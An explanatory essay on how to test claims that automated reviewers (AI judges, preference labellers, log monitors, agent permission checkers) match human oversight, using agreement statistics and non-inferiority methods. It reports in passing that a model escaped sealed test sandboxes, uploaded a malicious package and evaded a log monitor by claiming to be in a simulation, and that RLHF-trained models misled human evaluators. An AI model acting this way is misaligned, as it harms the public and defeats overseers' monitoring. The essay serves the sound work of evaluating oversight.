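# What evidence should back a claim that automated oversight matches human oversight

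## What does it mean to say that automated oversight matches human oversight?

Automated oversight is the use of one AI model or program to judge, grade, filter or approve what another AI system writes or does. People once did most of this work, but language models now do much of it, partly because they are cheap and partly because the systems under review produce more text than anyone could read. Developers often say that the automated reviewer does the job as well as a person, or better. This claim can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

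The claim also leaves open which people the developer has in mind. The human comparator is the group of people the automated reviewer is measured against, including their training, time and incentives. A model can match a crowd worker who has thirty seconds per item and still fall well short of a specialist who has a free afternoon.

### The jobs that automated reviewers do

One oversight job is labelling preferences for training. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) gave PaLM 2, a Google language model, Reddit posts with two candidate summaries each and asked which summary was better. They asked twice, swapping the order of the summaries, and averaged the answers, because models sometimes favour a summary because of its position. They estimated that this labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

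Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard training method, uses such labels. People compare pairs of responses, and a separate model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score responses. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the original model so that its responses score higher. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same procedure, except that a model makes the comparisons.

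Grading answers is a second job. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) deals with AI judges, which are language models that rate, compare or classify outputs. The judges in this paper mark each answer pass or fail on every line of a checklist.

Models also review logs. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a search for cases in which its models had reached the open internet during security tests that were supposed to be sealed off. A simple scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. One person working full time would need about eighty years to review that many at a minute each. The search found the four serious incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as bad. This is good evidence about incidents like those four, but weaker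 evidence about kinds that nobody had yet seen. An earlier automated search had passed over the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

Finally, models approve agents' actions. A coding agent, which writes and runs code on its own, normally has to ask its user before acting outside its sandbox, the walled-off area where it may act freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature of OpenAI's agent Codex in which a separate agent, instead of the user, gives or refuses that permission. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a similar permission checker from Anthropic, which several of the company's subscription plans now use by default.

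These jobs differ in what makes a verdict right. The better of two summaries is largely the one people prefer, so agreement with people is a sensible measure. Whether a command will wipe a live database is a matter of fact, and people can get it wrong. A reviewer that agrees with people about such commands will also agree with their mistakes.

### Four claims in one word

In its simplest sense, "matches" means that the automated reviewer gives the same labels as people do. Lee and colleagues found that PaLM 2 agreed with the human choice of summary 78% of the time, and compared this with an earlier estimate that people agreed with one another 73–77% of the time. This comparison probably makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because the 78% comes only from pairs on which the human rater was highly confident, and those are presumably easier.

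A different claim is that the model could replace one member of a panel of human raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) points out that an agreement score does not settle this, because there is no accepted threshold and individual people also disagree with the majority. Its test leaves out each human rater in turn and checks whether the model matches the remaining raters about as well as the omitted person did. The paper treats a pass as grounds for using the model's labels on the rest of the data. That is reasonable where a single rater would have been enough, but less so where the panel was meant to let one rater catch mistakes another might make, because copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes.

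Neither claim establishes whether acting on the automated verdicts works as well as acting on human ones. In the same RLAIF study, PaLM 2 agreed with human raters on only about 72% of harmlessness comparisons, even with the best prompt. Yet evaluators judged 88% of replies harmless from the model trained with AI labels, against 76% from the model trained with human labels. Training can average out scattered errors in the labels but can also amplify a small consistent one, so the result may be better or worse than the agreement score suggests.

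Matching can also mean that the automated reviewer fails no worse than people in the cases that matter most. Anthropic tried a new set of log monitors on its security incidents. They caught the others but would have missed the one that worried the company most, in which a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, which misled the monitor. A tally of incidents caught would count this as a single miss. It would take a separate test to find out whether people reading the same transcript would have done better.

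### An example, and two ways of being wrong

A small invented example shows how far the claim about labels can come apart from the claim about serious failures. Suppose that a coding agent proposes 1,000 actions. Ten are dangerous and 990 are acceptable. A person and a model both review all of them, with these results:

| | Reviewer blocks it | Reviewer lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
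| Dangerous action | Caught: person 8, model 1 | Missed: person 2, model 9 | 10 |
| Acceptable action | False alarm: person 20, model 17 | Rightly approved: person 970, model 973 | 990 |

Suppose also that the person blocked everything the model blocked. The two then differ on seven dangerous actions and three acceptable ones, so they agree on 99% of the total. If two people doing this job agreed on 98%, the model would seem to match a person better than another person does. Cohen's kappa is a common measure that corrects for chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Here it is a respectable 0.78, even though the model let through nine of the ten dangerous actions.

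Three rates from the table show the failure. The miss rate is the share of bad cases the reviewer lets through, which is 20% for the person and 90% for the model. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases the reviewer blocks, which is 2.0% (20 of 990) for the person and 1.7% for the model. The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad, which is 1%.

A fair comparison needs both error rates, because either one is easy to bring down to zero. A reviewer that blocks everything misses no bad cases but has a 100% false-alarm rate. A reviewer that approves everything raises no false alarms, and at this base rate it gives the right verdict 99% of the time. That is more accurate than the person (97.8%) or the model (97.4%), even though it misses every bad case, so overall accuracy is nearly useless when bad cases are rare.

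Published claims do not always give both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that in internal evaluations the permission checker caught more dangerous actions than developers did when they clicked through the prompts. That result covers misses, but to conclude that the checker is the better reviewer, one would also want to compare its false-alarm rate with the developers' on the same actions.

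The same two errors distort the scores that AI judges hand out, by an amount that depends on the base rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If θ is the true share of right answers, the share that this judge marks as right will on average be

p = 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ).

With the same judge, a weak model whose true score is 20% will appear to score 42%, and a strong model whose true score is 90% will appear to score 84%. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* therefore recommends reporting a judge's false-accept and false-reject rates against gold labels (verdicts that the evaluators take as correct), both overall and for each line of the checklist.

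### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

Two measured error rates will almost never be identical, so anyone claiming a match needs to state how close is close enough. Medicine has established terms for this, because a new treatment that is only about as good as the old one can still be worth having if it is cheaper or easier on the patient. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) sets out three kinds of finding. Each depends on the position of the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data.

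Let d be the person's miss rate minus the model's, so a positive d favours the model. Let Δ be the margin, the largest difference the evaluators are willing to ignore. They must fix Δ before they see the results.

| Finding | Null hypothesis that the data must reject | Where the whole interval for d must lie |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority: the model is better | d ≤ 0 | Above 0 |
| Non-inferiority: the model is not worse by as much as the margin | d ≤ −Δ | Above −Δ |
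| Equivalence: the two differ by less than the margin | d ≤ −Δ or d ≥ Δ | Between −Δ and Δ |

With a margin of five percentage points, the model is non-inferior if the interval for d runs from −3 to +6. It is not superior, because the interval includes zero, and it is not equivalent, because the model might be better by more than five points. If the interval runs from −4 to −1, the model is worse than the person but still non-inferior, because the shortfall is smaller than the one the evaluators agreed to accept. The false-alarm rate needs the same test with its own margin. The two margins need not be equal, because an extra deleted database does more harm than an extra interruption.

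When a model will replace people, non-inferiority is usually the right standard. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) replace one human label per item with a model's and compare the panel's agreement before and after. They note that an equivalence test would reject a model that raised agreement, even if it did so by being more reliable than a typical rater. Their default margin lets disagreement grow by at most a tenth. If a panel of three people scores 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its disagreement is 0.40, the margin is 0.04, and the mixed panel has to stay reliably above 0.56. Equivalence makes more sense where disagreement is informative and a model that removed it would do harm. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) tests for equivalence and bases its margin on how much human raters already vary among themselves.

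No formula gives the margin. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, suggests asking how large an advantage for the old standard would be acceptable given what the new method offers. Axelsson also describes how margins can add up unnoticed. If treatment B is non-inferior to A, and C is non-inferior to B, C may still be worse than A by more than the margin. This problem is likely to arise with AI judges, because the easiest thing to compare a new judge with is the previous judge. With a margin of five points at each step, the second judge could be almost ten points worse than the people the first one replaced.

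### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A small study can miss even large differences between two methods, so finding no statistically significant difference doesn't show that they perform equally well. Evaluators often draw that conclusion anyway, without setting a margin.

Suppose that evaluators plant 20 bad actions, for which they know the right verdict, among the actions that a person reviews, and another 20 among those that a model reviews. The person misses two (10%) and the model misses six (30%). A standard test (Fisher's exact test) gives p = 0.24, well above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the interval for d runs roughly from −44 to +4 points. The data are equally consistent with no difference and with a model whose miss rate is 40 points higher than the person's. With 200 planted cases each and the same miss rates, the interval would run from about −28 to −12, which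 would show that the model does worse than the person.

*Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) points out that if a replication study counts a non-significant result as success, a small enough sample will virtually always produce one. The mistake of treating a non-significant difference as equivalence has a long history in medicine. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them, the claim of equivalence followed a non-significant test for superiority. Only 23% used an appropriate test with a boundary set in advance.

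Some research on AI feedback also treats the lack of a significant difference as a match. When evaluators compared the RLAIF and RLHF models of Lee and colleagues directly, they preferred the RLAIF model's output 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. The paper describes the two as "equally preferred", which a footnote defines as a win rate not significantly different from 50%. The figures are close, but judging whether they are close enough requires considering the width of the confidence interval and setting a margin for acceptable difference, and the footnote's definition includes neither. A smaller comparison of 70 examples on accuracy, coverage and coherence also found no significant difference, and the researchers rightly called for more systematic analysis. In a simple preference vote, 70 examples would estimate a win rate near 50% only to within about 12 percentage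 points either way.

The usual way to test for equivalence is a procedure called two one-sided tests, which Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*. One tests the assumption that the true difference lies above the upper bound of the equivalence margin, and the other tests the assumption that it lies below the lower bound. Researchers may conclude equivalence only if the data reject both assumptions. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a paper on AI judges, human annotators rated 250 pairs of texts on a five-point scale where 3 meant equal quality. No average differed significantly from 3, but that alone was not evidence of equality, so the researchers also tested the averages against a margin of 0.30 that they had set beforehand. All of them passed.

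A test that is too easy cannot show equivalence, even with a large sample and a proper margin. If every planted case is blatant, a careful reviewer and a careless one will both catch them all, and the careless one will pass as equivalent. Such a test lacks what the European Medicines Agency calls assay sensitivity, the ability of a trial to detect differences that exist. Without it, a trial is more likely to falsely find equivalence or non-inferiority, but not superiority. Axelsson adds that investigators who hope to find similarity can benefit from a poorly run trial. Developers who hope to report a match are in the same position, so their choice of test cases needs as much scrutiny as their statistics.

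## How good is the human review it is compared with?

The choice of people can change the result as much as the choice of test cases, but published reports often say very little about the people. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks, mostly for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 give a human baseline (the score people achieved on the same test), but only one gives the time limit people had.

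### A parity claim that a stricter comparison overturned

In machine translation, for example, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that Microsoft's system matched professional translators. They showed bilingual crowd workers one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The system averaged 69.0 and a set of professional translations averaged 68.5. The researchers defined parity as the lack of a statistically significant difference, which cannot establish equivalence. But each average was based on at least 1,827 ratings, so the true averages were probably close. The bigger problems were who did the rating and what they saw.

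Microsoft could have claimed either parity or superhuman performance, depending on which human translations it chose for comparison. The system tied with translations that a vendor's staff had made from scratch. It significantly beat a set (scored at 67.3) that people had made by correcting Google Translate's output, and it beat the test's official human translations (scored at 62.1) by a wide margin.

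Two groups then re-examined the claim. For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) hired professional translators with at least three years' experience to compare the human and machine versions side by side, sometimes as single sentences and sometimes as whole news articles. A later joint paper by the two groups, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), reports that on single sentences, the translators judged the machine's version more faithful to the Chinese 49.5% of the time and the human's 41.4%, which was not a significant difference. On whole articles, they preferred the human version by a significant margin, 52.0% to 37.0%.

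So hiring professionals was not enough, because they also needed context to catch mistakes that show only across sentences. In one article, the human translator used the same name for an app throughout, while the machine translation used three different names. The criterion also mattered, since other translators, who judged only which text was better English, preferred the human version even on single sentences.

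Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, also examined the test sentences. About half of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and so easier to translate again. Raters ranked the human translations significantly higher on the sentences originally written in Chinese, but saw no significant difference on the rest. When Toral and colleagues reanalyzed Microsoft's own crowd ratings using only the Chinese originals, the human translations again came out significantly ahead.

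They then compared two groups of raters, both of which could see the neighbouring sentences. Two professional translators ranked the human versions well above the machine's. For three bilingual researchers in language technology, the gap was little more than a third as large and not statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more than the researchers did (kappa of 0.25 against 0.13), though both figures are low.

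These re-evaluations were small. Toral and colleagues used five raters in total, and Läubli and colleagues used four for each criterion. Microsoft's system also translated one sentence at a time, so judging whole articles exposed a weakness that later systems may not share. Läubli and colleagues point out that they tested a slightly different hypothesis from Microsoft's, and that their result does not imply an error on either side. That seems right, since professionals reading whole articles could tell a difference that crowd workers reading single sentences could not.

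The same could easily happen with automated oversight. A command that looks harmless by itself may be dangerous because of what the agent did ten steps earlier. A test on isolated commands would hide any advantage people gain from following the whole session.

### How often human raters agree

Most preference data has no independent right answer, so researchers usually judge raters by how often they agree with each other. OpenAI published agreement rates early in its work on human feedback. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters picked the best of four pieces of text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), they compared pairs of summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. More recently, in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch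 Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports.

| Task | Who agreed with whom | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four texts, 2019 | The researchers with one another | About 60% |
| Best of four texts, 2019 | The researchers with hired raters | 38% or 46%, depending on the task |
| Summaries, 2020 | Hired raters with one another | 72–73% |
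| Summaries, 2020 | Researchers with one another | 73% |
| Summaries, 2020 | Researchers who had discussed the cases | About 95% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Raters who had passed a screening test | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Raters who had not taken the test | 77.3% |
| Research reports, 2026 | Experts with one another | 71.4% |

Raters guessing between two options would agree about half the time, so 72% agreement is not high. The experts in 2026 agreed no more often than the hired raters in 2020, although research reports are probably harder to compare than summaries. InstructGPT's screening test did not increase agreement either, since the raters who skipped it agreed more often than those who took it.

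The 95% figure suggests that more of the disagreement over summaries came from things people had overlooked than from differences in taste. Some of the increase may have come from one researcher giving way to another. Even so, a panel that confers is a very different standard of comparison from a rater working alone. Lee and colleagues compared PaLM 2 with a figure of 73–77%, which probably comes from this same work on summaries, and it describes people who had not conferred.

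A panel can be more reliable than its individual members, even without discussion. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers labelled German TikTok comments for hate speech and agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.47. A domain expert labelled 120 of the same items without seeing the workers' answers. The expert's kappa was 0.65 with individual workers and 0.73 with their majority vote.

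This complicates the claim that a model agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the 71.4% agreement between experts as a practical upper limit for models trained on their labels. The limit is higher, because a model that sides with the majority still agrees with two of the three experts when they split. The experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs, so a model that always sided with the majority would agree with a randomly chosen expert about 85% of the time. A model that only matched the 71.4% would agree with the experts as often as a single expert does, but much less often than the panel's majority does.

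Published agreement also depends on which ratings the researchers keep. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected up to five ratings per response, kept the three that agreed most and removed raters the team did not trust. This raised kappa for helpfulness, weighted to count large disagreements more heavily than small ones, from 0.465 to 0.706. Such cleaning may improve the training data, but the higher figure no longer shows how much typical raters agree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined the individual ratings behind HelpSteer2 and found that in 24% of pairs, raters preferred different responses and at least one rater had more than a slight preference.

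*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 for agreement between raters, using specialists for science, code and languages other than English. Specialist knowledge probably doesn't fully explain this, because kappa was also above 0.8 in the general-purpose data. Omar and colleagues measured much lower agreement, 0.28 on a similar scale, in MultiPref, a dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) describes as having two raters with relevant graduate degrees and two crowd workers for every pair. Most of the datasets Omar and colleagues tested in which people compared AI-generated outputs scored below 0.2.

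Scores this low make a match almost meaningless. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that labelled at random began to pass their replacement test once human agreement fell below 0.1. They advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2.

A single agreement rate also doesn't distinguish opposite verdicts from milder disagreements. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house annotators with members of the public on 209 pairs of responses. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the rest, one group saw a tie where the other saw a winner. Depending on how evaluators count ties, the public can look rather unreliable or nearly as good as the trained staff.

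### Raters who approve wrong answers

People can also agree and be wrong, so where a right answer exists it is better to measure error directly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured evaluators' errors on model outputs from before and after training with human feedback. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

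Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, checked the answers to the questions. They had three minutes to check each answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten engineering and computer science students checked the programs. They had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. The researchers knew the right verdicts because several people without a time limit had settled the answer to each question, and an average of 34 automated tests had checked each program.

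The training hardly changed how often the models were right, but it changed how often people believed them:

| Task | Wrong outputs that people approved | All verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for this task | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 42.9% before, 58.5% after |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |
| Programs | 29.6% before, 47.9% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |

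The middle column is the evaluators' miss rate on items that the model got wrong both before and after training. A 58.5% error rate on a yes-or-no verdict is worse than chance. Lack of effort does not seem to explain it, since the evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs than on those written before training. The trained models were better at inventing convincing evidence, and their faulty programs could pass the few tests an evaluator had time to write.

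Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs in the training setup may explain much of the result. The code cut the passages so short that the question-answering model usually could not have known the answer, and the reward model did not see the passage at all. This left persuasiveness as the main thing to reward. When they fixed these problems in one experiment, the model's accuracy rose during training along with its reward, but they did not repeat the human evaluation. Wen's team replied that cutting texts short is common in practice, and that withholding the passage imitated raters with no time to check it.

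The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it affects the measurements of human evaluators much less. Real evaluators did approve those wrong answers, and the error rates measured before RLHF do not depend on it. Even then, with three minutes per question, the evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time, so an AI judge that merely matched them would be a poor one.

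### What a fair human baseline reports

A reader can interpret a comparison with people only after learning who they were and how they worked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, the testing conditions and the resources available to them. It also asks for any differences between the human test and the AI test. If there was no human baseline, developers should explain why and offer some other point of reference. These requirements carry over well to automated oversight, with a few additions:

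- Recruitment and training. The report should cover any screening, practice and removal of raters. Läubli and colleagues slipped in translations with shuffled words to catch careless reading, and recruited a replacement for one translator who did badly on them.
- Instructions. InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same people could therefore give different verdicts on the same response. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of 284 papers in which people evaluated long AI-written texts, found that the qualities they judged varied greatly from study to study.
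- Time and resources. A reviewer who can run the code or read the whole session is doing a different job from one who sees a single line. If the model has access to something that the people lack, the report should mention it.
- Incentives. Wen and colleagues designed their bonuses for the programming task to discourage answers of "50% sure", and they warn readers not to treat the stated confidence as a true probability.
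- Sample size. The number of people and the number of judgements are separate figures. Toral and colleagues collected 6,675 pairwise judgements, which is a lot of evidence about five people and not much about translators in general.
- Scoring. The report should give agreement before and after any filtering, and score people and models in the same way. Comparing a model's best attempt with the average person would flatter the model.

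### Ordinary review or careful review?

Even with a fully documented baseline, evaluators must choose which kind of human review to measure. One view is that they should measure review as it actually happens, with its time pressure and boredom, because that is what the automated reviewer will replace. Requiring the automated reviewer to match an ideal that nobody practises could leave something worse in place. Untimed experts are also too expensive to use at scale, as Wen and colleagues note, so most developers train and test their models on quicker judgements.

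The opposing view is that ordinary review can be so poor that matching it means little. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, for instance, testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous actions. A comparison with current practice also ignores that a company might improve its review by giving reviewers more time or fewer prompts. And people who hear that a model "matches human oversight" probably assume that the human reviewers were paying attention.

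Which human comparator to use depends on the decision. Suppose that users clicking through prompts miss 60% of dangerous actions, a model misses 30%, and two engineers with an hour per case miss 5%. Replacing the users with the model would halve the number of missed actions, but the model would still miss six times as many as the engineers. The comparison with users is the right one for deciding whether to switch from today's arrangement. The comparison with engineers matters more for deciding how much harm the agent should be able to do, because it shows how many of the dangerous actions that people could catch would still get past the model.

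Both comparators are hard to measure well. People who know they are in a study, and who are paid more for correct verdicts, may try harder than ordinary users, but they may also know less about the project than the developer who normally approves the actions. Careful review is expensive, so samples tend to be small, and experts make mistakes too. On some tasks, even an expert with unlimited time cannot check the work.

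Testing a model against the same people who supplied its training labels can also mislead. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* called this "perilous" in 2019, because such a test shows that the model has learned what those raters reward, but not that they reward the right things.

A reasonable compromise is to have ordinary reviewers and the model judge every case, then send a careful panel the cases where the reviewers and the model disagree, plus a random sample of those where they agree. The random sample is essential because a mistake that both make doesn't show up as a disagreement.

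## How much agreement with held-out human ratings is enough?

Evaluators usually have people rate a sample of cases, run the judge on the same cases, and measure how often it agrees with them. The ratings should be held out, meaning they played no part in building, prompting or tuning the judge. No single agreement score is enough for every task, because people agree with one another far more on some tasks than on others. Researchers have therefore built tests that compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another.

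### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Like overall accuracy, it can make a poor judge look good when harmful items are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are harmful and a human rater labels all 1,000 correctly. A judge that calls every item fine agrees with the human on 95% of items but misses all 50 harmful ones.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

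κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters used each label just as often but assigned the labels at random. The person labels 95% of items "fine" and the judge labels 100% "fine", so Pₑ is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. That equals the observed agreement, so kappa is zero. A judge that catches 40 of the 50 harmful items and wrongly flags 30 of the acceptable ones agrees with the person 96% of the time, only one point more, but its kappa is 0.65.

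Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between raters on the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement we would expect if all the labels were shuffled across items. Alpha works with any number of raters, even if each rated only some of the items. Researchers can also set it to treat a gap between one star and five as worse than a gap between four and five. Alpha uses the same scale as kappa, and the judge that calls everything fine scores about −0.03.

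Neither measure treats a missed harmful item as worse than a false alarm, which is why kappa looked respectable in the invented coding-agent example.

Many papers report a correlation, which shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. A judge that marks every answer too low by the same amount can still have a perfect correlation. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had three experts score each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a reference answer, and gave 54 models the same task. Thirty-six models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score, but only 27 of those also did well enough on kappa. In the paper's example, a judge that scores about 0.3 points too low might reach a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

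A judge can also give consistent scores that don't match human ratings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97% of the responses, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with the average of nine human ratings and were 23 points too high on average. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same score all three times for 92% of the responses and had a correlation of 0.34. Stronger models would probably do better, but repeating a test on them would still not show whether people agree with their scores.

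### Why human agreement sets the scale

Judging agreement by the same scale on every task can be very misleading, because people agree with each other more on some tasks than on others. One widely used scale calls any kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial". When Omar and colleagues ran their replacement test on star ratings of restaurant reviews, people had an alpha of 0.72, mixed panels of people and a model had 0.77 to 0.79, and every model passed. On the quality of image captions, the best mixed panel had a higher alpha, 0.85, but no model passed because people alone had 0.87.

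Comparing the judge with a majority vote seems like an easy way to remove the noise of individual raters. But then it matters a great deal which human figure evaluators put next to the result. Suppose that three people and a judge label items as good or bad, and that each of the four is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. They would agree as follows:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
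| One person with another person | 68% |
| The judge with the majority of the three people | 74% |
| One person with a majority that includes that person's own vote | 84% |

The judge is exactly as good as each person. It looks better than a person if its agreement with the majority is compared with the 68% agreement between two people, because the majority makes fewer mistakes than an individual and is easier to agree with. Even a judge that was right only 75% of the time would agree with the majority on 70% of items. The judge looks worse than a person if the comparison is with the 84% agreement between a person and the majority, because each person helps to decide the majority and the judge doesn't.

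Han and colleagues avoid this by comparing the judge with each expert separately. The experts' kappa with one another averaged 0.80. A judge counts as "human-like" if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average, and 23 models met this standard. The standard is rough because the standard deviation comes from only three values, one for each pair of experts, and it becomes easier to meet the more those values differ.

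Another four models agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with one another. The researchers call these "super-consistent" and leave open whether the models are more reliable than people or are oversimplifying hard cases. Agreement scores can't show which is right, because matching the majority raises them even when the majority is wrong.

### The Alternative Annotator Test, step by step

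The test by Calderon and colleagues compares the model and a human annotator with the same group of other people, so neither has the advantage of having voted. It needs at least three annotators and works like this:

1. **Leave one person out.** Remove annotator A from the panel. For each item, work out what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as A, and what share gave the same label as the model. For numerical ratings, use the distance from the others' ratings instead.
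2. **Compute the advantage probabilities.** The model's advantage probability is the share of items on which it matches the others at least as well as A does. A's is the share on which A matches them at least as well as the model. Ties count for both. If the model does better on 15 of 100 items, A does better on 20 and they tie on 65, the model has 0.80 and A has 0.85.
3. **Apply the cost margin.** Subtract a margin, ε, from A's probability, because human labels cost more. The suggested margin is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. Then use a paired t-test to check whether the model's probability is significantly higher than what is left. If A is an expert, the model has to beat 0.65, and it does so with a p-value of about 0.006. If A is a crowd worker, it has to beat 0.75, and the p-value is about 0.20.
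4. **Correct for multiple tests.** Repeat this for every annotator. Each extra test is another chance of a false win, so the researchers use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which keeps the expected share of false wins to 5%. Suppose that A is an expert and the p-values for the other two annotators are 0.03 and 0.20. With three tests, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.009 and the next below about 0.018, so only the win over A counts.
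5. **Compute the winning rate.** This is the share of annotators the model beats. It has to be at least 0.5. Here it is one in three, so the model fails. Without the correction it would have beaten two of the three and passed.

In this example, A matches the other annotators slightly better than the model does, but the model can still win because of the margin. The result therefore depends heavily on the margin chosen. When the researchers varied it, nearly every model they checked failed on nearly every dataset at margins below 0.05, and nearly every model passed at margins above 0.3.

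Setting the widest margin for experts makes sense for a research team that has to pay them, but it is harder to defend for oversight, where the tasks that need experts are often the ones in which mistakes do the most harm. Calderon and colleagues do say that the harm from mistakes can be a reason to choose a different margin, and that a stricter winning rate may suit high-stakes uses.

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed with some way of prompting it. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a model passes. GPT-4o passed on a task that required choosing among 16 kinds of relationship between two words, though it matched the majority label only 38% of the time, but it failed at comparing chatbot conversations, where it matched the majority 68% of the time. Two crowd workers agreed with each other on only a third of items in the word task, while the experts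 who compared conversations agreed on two-thirds.

This test can also mislead when some labels are rare. In one dataset, experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency with the original article. A small model from Mistral, much like the judge that calls everything fine, also gave mostly top scores. It was the only model to pass on consistency, yet its scores across the whole dataset correlated at just 0.12 with the experts'. The researchers suggest giving rare labels more weight and testing each quality separately instead of pooling them.

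They also prove that, for categorical labels, the best possible judge under their test always gives the majority label. This is reasonable when the right answer is whatever most people think. But when a question has a factual answer, a judge scores lower for being right where the majority is wrong.

### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test requires a record of who gave each label, and the same people have to label many of the items. Eleven of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues used don't meet these requirements, often because many annotators labelled only a few items each. Their AltRA-Test requires only that each item have at least three human labels, and it doesn't use the annotators' identities.

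It resamples the dataset 300 times. Each round draws items at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. For each item drawn, it picks three of the human labels at random to form a panel, then makes a second version of the panel in which the model's label replaces one of the three. It then computes alpha for the human panels (Rₕ) and for the mixed ones (Rₘ). The spread of the results across rounds shows how much they depend on which items happened to be in the dataset.

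The margin adapts to how much the people disagree:

ε = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − Rₕ)

Here k is the number of labels in each panel, and k_c is three, the panel size for which the researchers calibrated c. With the default c of 0.1, the margin is 0.04 in the earlier example of three people with an agreement of 0.60. With six labels it would be 0.02, because one label in six affects the panel's agreement less than one in three. The model passes if Rₘ − Rₕ + ε is above zero in at least 95% of the rounds.

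When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairings passed. The task mattered more than the choice of model. Every model passed on the restaurant reviews, and none passed on four datasets, including those on hate speech and persuasiveness. The mixed panels agreed more than the human panels in 49 of the 71 passes, and slightly less, but within the margin, in 12.

One dataset of photographs had known right answers, so the researchers could check whether passing the test went with being accurate. People were right 94% of the time on average. The researchers tried 45 combinations of model and prompt, and nine were at least as accurate as the people. Eight of those nine passed the test, and none of the other 36 did. This is good evidence for the test, though recognising objects in photographs is much more clear-cut than most oversight.

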